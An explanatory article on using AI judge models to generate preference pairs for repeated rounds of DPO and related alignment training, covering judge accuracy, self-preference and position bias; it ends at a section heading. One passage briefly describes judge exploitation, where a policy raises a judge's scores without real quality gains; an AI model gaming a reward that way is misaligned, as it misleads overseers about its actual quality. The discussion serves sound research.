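# Using AI judge models to make preference data for repeated rounds of alignment training

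## How judge verdicts become training data, round by round

Preference training is a late stage in making an AI assistant. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and engineers then usually train it on examples of good answers to user requests. The resulting model follows instructions but can still give unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe answers, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. People can pick the better of two answers to an open-ended question even though nobody has a formula for a good one, and preference training uses many such picks to adjust the model. The model being trained is called the policy. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected).

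The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

A language model, or a smaller ranking model, can replace people as the judge that scores or compares answers. In each round, a team trains the policy on the judge's verdicts, samples new answers from the updated policy, and sends them to the judge.

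### Why human labels run short

The obvious reason to use AI judges instead of human annotators is price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated the cost of labeling one comparison of two summaries. At September 2023 prices, asking GPT-4 twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, came to $0.06. A commercial annotation service would have charged about $0.67 for a person to read the same 304 words, before any cost of training the annotators. The gap has since widened. Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the 2026 price at roughly $1 to more than $10 for a human label and less than one cent for an AI label.

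RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), and a team that changes its mind about what the model should do has to collect new ones. Repeated rounds add to this work because each label compares two particular answers, which the policy may no longer give after training. Five rounds with human annotators would mean five annotation campaigns, run one after another.

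The quality of human preference data is also a concern. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human performance. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) adds that human raters often disagree too much on complex reasoning and coding tasks to give a clear signal.

### One round, step by step

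The experiment by Yuan and colleagues is a good example because each step is simple. They used Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta.

At the start of each round, a separate, fixed model wrote prompts in imitation of a small human-written set. The policy answered each prompt four times, with enough sampling randomness for the answers to differ. The judge then assessed each answer separately against five criteria, giving a short justification and a score from 0 to 5. Because the same answer could get different scores each time it was judged, the researchers averaged three scores per answer. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest the rejected one. If those two averages were equal, the prompt yielded no pair.

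Suppose the four answers to a prompt have average scores of 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0. The team pairs the first answer with the last and discards the middle two. The pair records only which answer scored higher, so the judge's 2.3-point margin is lost unless the team keeps it.

The first pass through this procedure produced 3,964 preference pairs. The model trained on them wrote and scored the answers for the second pass, which produced 6,942 pairs. In this experiment the policy judged its own answers, which is called self-rewarding. The steps are the same with an external judge.

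### The training step

Yuan and colleagues trained on their pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For one pair, DPO minimises this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_c - d_r)\big), \qquad d_c = \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}, \qquad d_r = \log\frac{p_r}{q_r}$$

The subscript *c* marks the chosen answer and *r* the rejected one. For each answer, *p* is the probability that the policy would write exactly that text in reply to the prompt, and *q* is the probability that the reference model would. Papers usually call the policy π_θ and the reference model π_ref. The reference model is a frozen model, normally a copy of the policy from before training. The natural logarithm of each fraction is *d*, the answer's log-ratio. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative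 if less. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference model.

In one example, β is 0.1, the chosen log-ratio is +2 and the rejected log-ratio is −1. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The log-ratios differ by 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) = 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. Before training, when the policy and reference are identical, both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The policy has therefore moved in the right direction on this pair, though not far. For σ to reach 0.9 at this β, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 22.

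The 0.574 is the probability that the chosen answer wins the comparison, according to a reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF goal of maximizing reward minus β times a measure of drift from the reference model. The best policy for that goal is exactly the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, sets the probability that one answer beats another at σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, leaving the expression inside σ above, so DPO needs no separate reward model. The 0.3 is the margin between the policy's implied rewards for the two answers,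 not the judge's margin.

The gradient of the loss is largest for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. If the log-ratios in the example had been −1 and +2 instead of +2 and −1, the loss would have been 0.854 and the gradient about a third larger. The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, the rejected one faster, and that some of the freed probability may go to text that appears in neither answer.

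The formula does not depend on who marked the pair. Rafailov and colleagues had a fixed set of human labels in mind, but a judge's verdicts can be used in the same way, including the wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does.

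### Why each round needs new answers

DPO can train on answers from any source, including one large set of pairs that a team buys or downloads. The argument for using the policy's own answers instead is that DPO changes the relative probability of the two answers in each pair. If the policy would almost never write either answer, much of the training goes into behaviour that no user will see, and the policy's habitual mistakes stay out of the data. Song describes this as distribution shift. When the policy wrote both answers, the rejected one is a mistake the policy actually makes.

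Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much it helps to train on answers from a more recent version of the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user prompts, used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best and worst answers, and varied only how often they updated the model that wrote the answers to match the model in training. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's.

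| Training | Answers refreshed | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 5 steps | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | every step | 83.1 |

A different evaluator, GPT-4o, gave lower figures but showed the same pattern, with 38.3 for offline training and about 60 for the other three. The offline answers came from the starting model itself, so the gap reflects the answers becoming outdated as the model trained, not a mismatch with some other model's answers. Refreshing the answers at every step was only slightly better than refreshing them every ten steps. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, even refreshing every 100 steps matched the fully online methods.

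A round is usually longer than that, since the team trains on a whole batch of pairs before sampling again, and the gain from one extra round can be much smaller. When Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) added a second round to DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, the win rate on a similar benchmark rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. Some of that gain may be due to the 20,000 prompts added in the second round. There is little doubt that iteration helps, since *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) lists five other works in which iterative methods beat purely offline training. However, generating new answers takes computing time, and Song warns that iteration can amplify errors when the starting policy is weak.

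Some researchers argue, under the name Delta Learning, that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters more than their source. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, independently took their chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. This is an easy way to build one good dataset, and it weakens any claim that preference data must come from the policy. It is less useful to a team that wants to keep improving a model that has already learned from that contrast.

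### Using the score directly as a reward

A judge's output can also train a policy without any pairs. In direct reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In the version Lanchantin and colleagues used, the four scores from the earlier example (4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0, with a mean of about 3.4) become roughly +0.9, +0.3, +0.3 and −1.4. Training raises or lowers each answer's probability by a corresponding amount. All four answers and the size of the gaps between their scores therefore affect training, whereas DPO would have received the same pair if the scores had been 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9.

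Lee and colleagues tried an indirect and a direct way of using a judge in reinforcement learning. In the indirect version, they trained a reward model on the judge's comparisons of paired answers, then trained the policy against that reward model. The reward model had only seen answers from the initial policy, so it became less reliable as the policy changed. In the direct version, they asked the judge to rate each new answer from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gave each, and used the result as the reward. When both versions used the same small judge, human raters preferred the direct version's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the indirect version.

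Neither DPO nor direct reinforcement learning is better on every benchmark. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model's scores to train with both online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO did better on AlpacaEval (83.1 to 75.2), but GRPO did better on a harder benchmark with GPT-4o as evaluator (54.3 to 50.4). Lambert, summarising several controlled comparisons, puts DPO and its variants slightly behind. They are appealing because they are simpler. Wang and colleagues note that PPO, the older algorithm behind most RLHF, has to hold four models in memory at once.

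The difference also affects how well findings from one setting apply to the other. Some experiments on judge exploitation, where the judge's scores rise but real quality does not, use direct reinforcement learning. In that setting, a flaw in the judge can influence every update through the size of the scores as well as their order. In DPO done in rounds, the same flaw acts only through which answer wins, and the team can inspect the model before the next batch. Both settings probably produce the same kinds of failure, but not necessarily at the same speed.

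### From Constitutional AI to current practice

Judge-made preference data for assistants goes back to December 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. They showed a model two answers to a harmful prompt and asked which was better according to a written principle, drawn from a list of about ten. They trained a preference model on the verdicts and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The AI supplied only the harmlessness labels, while humans still supplied those for helpfulness.

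In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, and those from the model trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the harmless dialogue task, raters judged 88% of the AI-label model's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-label model's.

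DPO appeared that May, and in December Xu and colleagues made it iterative. They sampled four answers per prompt, kept the best and worst according to a fixed reward model, and trained again. A month later Yuan and colleagues replaced the fixed reward model with the policy itself and reported that the model improved at both answering and judging over three iterations.

By 2026 this had become ordinary practice. Lambert writes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now consist of a strong model's judgments of other models' answers, and he recommends them as the starting point for most practitioners. Human labels are still used, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes a corrected form of DPO for teams that have many AI labels and a few reliable human ones. In his survey, Song divides the process into three stages (producing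 answers, evaluating them, and putting the verdicts into a form that a training method can use). He stresses that the stages form a loop, because each trained model determines what the next round has to evaluate. In his reading of the literature, a more reliable evaluator often brings larger gains than a modified training objective.

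## Choosing the judge and measuring its accuracy

If Song is right about evaluators, the judge deserves at least as much care as the loss function. The simplest choice is to use the policy itself as the judge, which requires no second model. A team can also pay for verdicts from a stronger outside model or train a smaller judge for the task. It can split the judging between a cheap model and an expensive one, and a weak judge can judge more accurately when it has a good answer to compare against. The cost of each option is fairly easy to work out, but accuracy is harder because the team has to test the judge against some other standard, usually human judgments.

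### Agreement with human rankings

The standard test uses answers that people have already ranked. The judge scores them without seeing the ranking, and its pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs it puts in the same order as the people did. Random guessing would give about 50%.

Yuan and colleagues ran this test on their self-rewarding model with data from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people wrote and ranked several answers to each prompt. Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions and answers, matched the human ranking 65.1% of the time. Adding examples of judging to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy to 78.7%, and it rose further to 80.4% after the first round of DPO and 81.7% after the second.

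Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no scores out of 5 or written justifications, so the researchers had the fine-tuned model write judgments containing both. They kept only the judgments whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Many of the scores were 4, so they also discarded some examples with that score to make the set more balanced. That left 1,630 examples for training the same model and 541 for the test.

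The procedure needed this small set of judging examples to work. Without them, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give drifted towards 4. Two rounds then yielded fewer than 1,000 usable preference pairs, compared with almost 11,000 with the examples. Learning to judge did not harm the model's ordinary answers, which won about as often as they lost against those of a model without the judging examples.

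The later gains in accuracy are less certain, because a rise of three points over two rounds is about the size of the sampling error in a test this small. The researchers added no judging examples after the start, and they suggest, plausibly, that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. A stricter measure, the share of prompts on which the judge reproduced the complete human ranking, rose from 10.1% to 13.1% with the judging examples and was 14.3% in both later rounds. Ties probably explain much of the gap between 14.3% and 81.7%, since a judge that gives two answers the same score cannot reproduce a strict ranking.

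The test also differs from the judge's task in training. Different people wrote the test answers, so those answers vary quite a lot. In a training round, the judge has to rank several answers from one policy, which tend to be much more alike.

### Why a small calibration set misleads

A test set becomes much less informative once a team has used it to tune the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories of code, the judge gave exactly the same score as the human experts on 80% of those directories. With the same instructions, exact agreement on the full set of 54 directories was 51.9%. If the larger set includes the 15, as Wahi's description implies, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%.

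Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored only the 15 directories. A strong model labelled the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Part of the drop may therefore come from the judge disagreeing with that model, and nobody knows how well the judge would have matched people on those 39.

Even without any tuning, 15 cases would have been too few to measure the judge's accuracy well. Twelve matches out of 15 are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error around 80% is about 3.5 points either way, which is precise enough to separate a good judge from a mediocre one but not to rank two good ones. The practical rule is to set aside a few hundred human-labelled comparisons, preferably between answers from the current policy, and never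 to tune on them.

### Training the judge as well as the policy

In the self-rewarding set-up, DPO trains the model to answer, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, adds direct training for the judge. The model takes on a third role, the meta-judge, in which it judges its own judgments.

The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the judging examples from the self-rewarding study. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge then compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and decided which applied the scoring criteria more accurately. The researchers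 converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and paired the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated one. They then used DPO to train the model on these pairs of judgments and the usual pairs of answers.

The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, compared with 35.5% when the researchers left out the judge training. A self-judging policy saves the fee for an outside model, but it still requires the computation for 385,000 judgments per round, 11 for each of 35,000 answers.

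The effect on the judge is much less clear. Its agreement with human rankings from Open Assistant was 63.2% before the first round and 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% after the four successive rounds, so it ended about where it started. The researchers suspect that the policy's answers had grown unlike the human-written ones in the test. Without the meta-judge, agreement fell from 63.0% in the first round to 61.5% in the fourth, so the steady rise in the 70-billion-parameter model did not recur in this smaller one.

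The researchers also tested the judge on 170 pairs of answers written by the starting model, which is closer to what happens in a training round, and treated GPT-4's verdicts as correct. After four rounds, the judge with meta-judge training agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of the pairs, compared with 53.0% for the judge without it and 56.0% for the original Llama model. All three figures are close to chance. Both trained judges agreed with GPT-4 more often, about 64% of the time, on pairs that each had picked as the best and worst of seven answers. Picking the extremes of a larger group seems to make up for some of the judge's weakness, which may be why the policy could improve so much under such a poor judge.

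The meta-judge quickly became biased. When two judgments gave different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. When the two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge picked whichever came first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The researchers used judgment pairs only in the first two rounds and trained on answers alone after that. Because one model filled all three roles, nothing outside it could correct these biases.

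Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, supplied an outside check without human preference labels by building answer pairs in which they already knew which answer should win. A language model first answered a user's prompt. It then wrote a slightly different prompt and a good answer to that one. The second answer is well written but does not quite address the original prompt, so it should lose.

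The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, produced 15 judgments of each pair, each with its reasoning. The researchers kept one judgment that matched the known verdict, or dropped the pair if none did. They fine-tuned the original model on the kept judgments, then repeated the process with the improved judge, which could judge more of the pairs correctly. Five rounds raised the judge's accuracy from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench, a widely used collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The same model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples reached 85.6%.

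The judge gained 13 points on RewardBench but only about one on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, where its agreement with human verdicts rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. On a third set, HelpSteer2, agreement rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Nearly all of the RewardBench gain came from safety questions and deliberately tricky chat questions. The judge may have learned mainly to spot answers that miss the point of the request, which is what the constructed pairs teach. That skill is useful, but it is less helpful in a training round, where both answers usually address the right request. The uneven gains are a good reason not to choose a judge by its place on a leaderboard.

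### A stronger model or a specialised one

Buying verdicts from a strong general model takes the least work because the model needs no training, and the verdicts are cheap. A smaller model trained only to judge can still do better. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a 32-billion-parameter judge called RISE.

Researchers trained the judge model RISE in two stages with about 40,000 examples. First, GPT-4o compared pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. The researchers kept its written analysis when it picked the right answer regardless of which was shown first, and fine-tuned RISE on those analyses. In the second stage, RISE wrote several analyses of each pair that GPT-4o had failed on, and the researchers used DPO to train it to favour the ones that reached the right verdict. RISE scored 92.7% on RewardBench,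 compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o.

Most papers on judges stop at measuring agreement, although a judge can agree well with a stronger one and still produce poor training data. Yu and colleagues also trained the same policy, an internal model at their company, on labels from each judge. The policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, the judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the two best and two worst became the pairs for DPO. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of answer quality scored out of 10, the policy's score rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o's labels and to 7.60 with RISE's.

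This result is encouraging, especially since GPT-4o did the grading, which if anything should have biased the scores towards its own labels. But it is a single comparison with no error estimate, and the reported scores are inconsistent. The overall score is supposed to combine the language and reasoning scores, yet in all three cases it is lower than both. RISE's lead over GPT-4o was 0.02 on language and 0.11 on reasoning, which cannot average to the overall lead of 0.20. It is safer to conclude that the trained judge's labels were at least as good as GPT-4o's. General models have also improved much since then, so the result does not show that a specialised 32-billion-parameter judge would beat the best of them today.

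### A teacher that corrects a small student

A team that samples many answers per prompt may not want an expensive judge to read all of them. *TS-Align* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two reward models. The student has about 370 million parameters and was trained on 40,000 human preferences, while the teacher has 13 billion parameters.

In each round the policy, Alpaca-7B, wrote 16 answers to each of 30,000 prompts. The student scored all 16 and picked the best and the worst. The teacher compared only those two and swapped them if it ranked them the other way, so it judged 60,000 answers per round instead of 480,000. The researchers then trained the policy on the corrected pairs with DPO, and retrained the student on the same pairs so that it would need less correction in the next round.

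The table gives each annotator's speed and the share of prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained policy to the original, averaged over seven test sets. The human labels came from existing datasets, and the policy trained on them had one round of training, while the other policies had two.

| Source of the labels | Speed (items per second) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 23.2 | 66.9 |
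| Student, then teacher | – | 69.7 |
| Teacher alone | 14.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 62.1 |
| Existing human labels | 0.027 | 60.4 |

Adding the teacher closed a little over half of the gap between the student and the teacher. Whether splitting the work between them is worthwhile depends on how much slower the teacher is. Here the student was only 1.6 times as fast as the teacher, so a team with this teacher might as well use it to score everything. The student was about 42 times as fast as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and splitting the work with a teacher that slow would save a lot of time.

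GPT-3.5 Turbo chose between only two answers per prompt, whereas the reward models picked the best and worst of 16, so its poor result does not show that it was the worst judge. Zhang and colleagues found that results generally improved as they sampled more answers. A judge cheap enough to run on many answers may therefore be more useful than a better one that is too expensive to run on more than two.

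### Giving the judge a reference answer

A weak judge often fails because it lacks the right answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the judge a good answer from a stronger model along with the two answers it had to compare. They instructed the judge to check facts against this reference and to mark down unnecessary material that was not in it.

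Eleven open models, judging with reference answers from GPT-4o, averaged 79.1% accuracy on five sets of human-labelled comparisons, up from 72.3% with a basic prompt and no reference. Some of that gain came from better instructions, because the researchers' own prompt without a reference reached 73.7%. The reference therefore added about five points. Weaker judges gained most. With the researchers' own prompts, adding a reference raised Llama-3-8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Showing the judge a reference without saying how to use it helped much less.

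Shi and colleagues then used the method for training. They bought reference answers to 60,000 prompts from DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model, for about $40. They fine-tuned two smaller models on these references, then had each model write five answers per prompt and judge its own answers, with or without the reference. Comparing every pair of answers took ten judgments per prompt, or 600,000 for each model. The table shows the results after one round of DPO. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests, and ArmoRM is a separately trained reward model with 8 billion parameters.

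| Judge for the DPO pairs | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| The policy, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The policy, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

With references, each policy judged its own answers about as usefully as a reward model trained on a large set of preference labels. The references added 2.3 to 5.6 points to self-judging, a modest part of the total gain. Self-judged DPO without references had already added 12 to 16 points, and fine-tuning on DeepSeek's answers had raised Llama's AlpacaEval score from 25.0 to 53.9. The knowledge in the references also comes from a stronger model, so this is not fully self-improvement. Still, for a team that can get good answers more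 easily than good preference labels, it probably gives the most improvement for the effort among these options.

The quality of the references affects the result, but not consistently. When the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, adding them to the judge's prompt raised the AlpacaEval score by only 1.8 points but the Arena-Hard score by 16.6. They don't explain this large difference, and one training run per condition is not enough to determine the cause.

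### When the judge and the policy are related

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers by more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because a strong model that often picks its own answers may have written the better ones.

Earlier studies tried to avoid this problem by counting only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and they treated it as bias if the judge still picked that answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this apparent bias is an artefact of the measurement. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be bad at judging answers to it, and might have picked a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

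In the control, the judge compares another model's wrong answer, instead of its own, with the same competing answer. Self-preference is then only the amount by which the judge favors its own wrong answer over the other model's. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% of being the better one, but only 6.5 points remained after subtracting the control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 33.5% to minus 7.6 points, so this model was harder on its own mistakes than on those of others. Across reruns of four earlier studies, the judge's difficulty with the question accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

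After the correction, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no bias on AlpacaEval prompts, but those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters kept 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models, then paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve the judge's answers. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving a single overall verdict, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

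The pairs in this experiment were only roughly equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, which is twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allowed within a pair. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a real difference in quality. Together, the two papers suggest that self-preference is real in some of the stronger models but much smaller than the early estimates.

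Self-preference bias matters little in an ordinary round of self-rewarding training, because the policy wrote all of the candidate answers and a preference for its own work does not favor one over another. The bias becomes a problem when a team mixes in answers from other models, or when a model from the same family grades the finished policy against a competitor.

Roytburg and colleagues' explanation for the artefact is more worrying for self-judging than self-preference is. If a model judges badly on questions it cannot answer, its verdicts are least reliable where the policy most needs correcting. Two other results fit this explanation. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model improved in most categories but hardly at all in mathematics and logical reasoning, and Shi and colleagues used reference answers to substantially improve both of their models on coding and mathematics. An unrelated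 judge of the same ability would not necessarily do better on these questions, but a judge that knows more or has a correct answer in front of it probably would.

### What a judge passes on through its labels

Preference labels alone, over thousands of pairs, are enough to pass a judge's particular weaknesses to another model. *TS-Align* shows this with a teacher and student over two rounds.

The teacher was good at recognising helpful answers and bad at recognising safe ones. On a test in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers, it agreed with them only 39.4% of the time, so it favoured the more harmful answer more often than not. The student started at 57.1% on the same test because its human training data also covered harmlessness. The teacher influenced the student only by ranking the two answers in each pair. The student's accuracy on the harmlessness test fell to 54.9%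 after one round of retraining on those pairs and to 48.6% after the second. Over the two rounds, its average accuracy on the helpfulness tests rose from 54.8% to 61.1%.

The weakness also affected a policy that had played no part in the earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on labels from the original student and another on labels from the final one. On harmlessness prompts, the first copy beat the untrained Mistral model 65.9% of the time and the second 60.4%. The average over all seven test sets rose slightly, from 69.6% to 70.4%, so a team that looked only at the average would have concluded that the judge had improved.

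## Turning judgments into chosen and rejected answers

DPO trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, but a judge outputs a short text that ends in a number or a letter. To turn these judgments into pairs, a team must make several small decisions, starting with how to word the judge's instructions. Each decision affects how much useful information and how much bias the policy picks up from the judge.

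### The judge prompt

Yuan and colleagues tried two prompts for having a model score answers out of 5, before giving it any examples of judging. One used a multiple-choice scale, in which the judge picked the description of quality that fitted best. The other used an additive rubric, in which an answer earned one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point was for a direct, well-organised reply written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The judge put 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people did when it used the additive rubric, compared with 26.6% when it used the multiple-choice scale.

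Guessing would get about half of the pairs right, so the difficulty of the task alone should not have brought the judge down to 26.6%. Most likely, it often gave both answers the same score, which counts as a miss whenever people ranked one above the other. An additive rubric replaces one vague decision with five narrower ones, which may help a weak judge use more of the scale. The comparison covers a single model from 2023, and current judges may depend much less on the format. Still, trying a few prompts on some human-labelled pairs before starting takes little effort.

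A judge prompt also defines what counts as better, sometimes in ways a team may not intend. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) includes the full judge prompts for Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss research institutions. Under the honesty prompt, a confident answer that is entirely wrong scores 1, and an equally wrong answer that expresses doubt scores 2. Expressing doubt lowers a correct answer's score from 5 to 4. The helpfulness prompt instructs the judge to value concise answers, but it describes a score of 4 as accurate and "extensive" and a score of 5 as "in-depth". Those descriptions could reasonably lead a judge to prefer the longer answer.

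### Averaging scores and reading probabilities

Averaging several sampled scores, as Yuan and colleagues did, also helps break ties. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that answers with only slight differences often got equal scores on the five-point scale. In its early experiments, 11 scores per answer worked best, and using more gave similar or worse agreement with people.

Suppose the scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the judgments are independent, averaging three of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.35, and averaging 11 reduces it to 0.18. Averaging only reduces random variation, so it doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as a judge's tendency to overrate long answers.

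A cheaper method works when the judge replies with a single digit. Before a language model picks its next token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, including each digit. If a judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5, the expected score is:

$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 4.1$$

For another answer, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which give an expected score of 3.8. The most likely digit is 4 for both answers, so a team that kept only the digit would have a tie. The expected score separates them with one judge call per answer. Lee and colleagues used the same calculation when they fed a judge's ratings directly into reinforcement learning.

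The method requires access to the judge's token probabilities, and a judge that must reply with one digit cannot write out its reasoning first. Yuan and colleagues' judge wrote a justification of up to 100 words before its score. A team can let the judge reason and then read the probabilities of the final digit, but those probabilities depend on the reasoning the judge wrote, so it is still useful to take several samples. An expected score also doesn't show how uncertain the judge is. It is 4.0 whether the judge puts all its probability on 4 or splits it evenly between 3 and 5.

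### Comparing two answers in both orders

A pairwise judge reads two answers and picks the better one. It doesn't use a rating scale, so it avoids the problem of many answers getting the same score, such as 4, but the order of the answers can influence its verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, define position bias as a tendency to favour an answer because of its position, regardless of its content. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, so that a judge that always picks the first answer will give conflicting verdicts.

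The simplest way to handle a contradiction is to discard the pair. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, did this in a November 2026 experiment on making Chinese essays sound less like AI writing. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared 382 pairs in both orders and picked the same answer both times in 307 of them, or 80%. Qian trained on 240 of these pairs and held back the other 67 for testing. All 382 pairs came from only 32 prompts, one judge model and one 0.6-billion-parameter policy, so another team could easily lose a much larger or smaller share.

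A verdict that stays the same when the two answers are swapped can still be wrong. Qian's judge picked the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs where its two verdicts matched. Swapping the order doesn't correct for a preference for shorter answers, because it doesn't change their length.

Discarding contradictory verdicts also removes the pairs the judge found closest, some of which may be informative. A team can instead record a contradiction as a tie, as Qian did when comparing finished models. Meta-Rewarding kept both verdicts but gave less weight to wins in the favoured position. If the item shown first wins 60% of all comparisons, a win in first place counts for 0.4 and a win in second place for 0.6. The paper used these weights to compare judgments, but they work equally well for answers. When the judge provides probabilities, a team can average them across the two orders. If the judge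 gives answer A a 0.9 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65.

When every pair of answers is judged, the number of judge calls grows faster than the number of answers. Four answers make six pairs, or 12 calls if each pair is judged in both orders, which is the same number as scoring each answer three times. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, or 240 calls, compared with 48 for scoring each answer three times.

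### Which answers to pair

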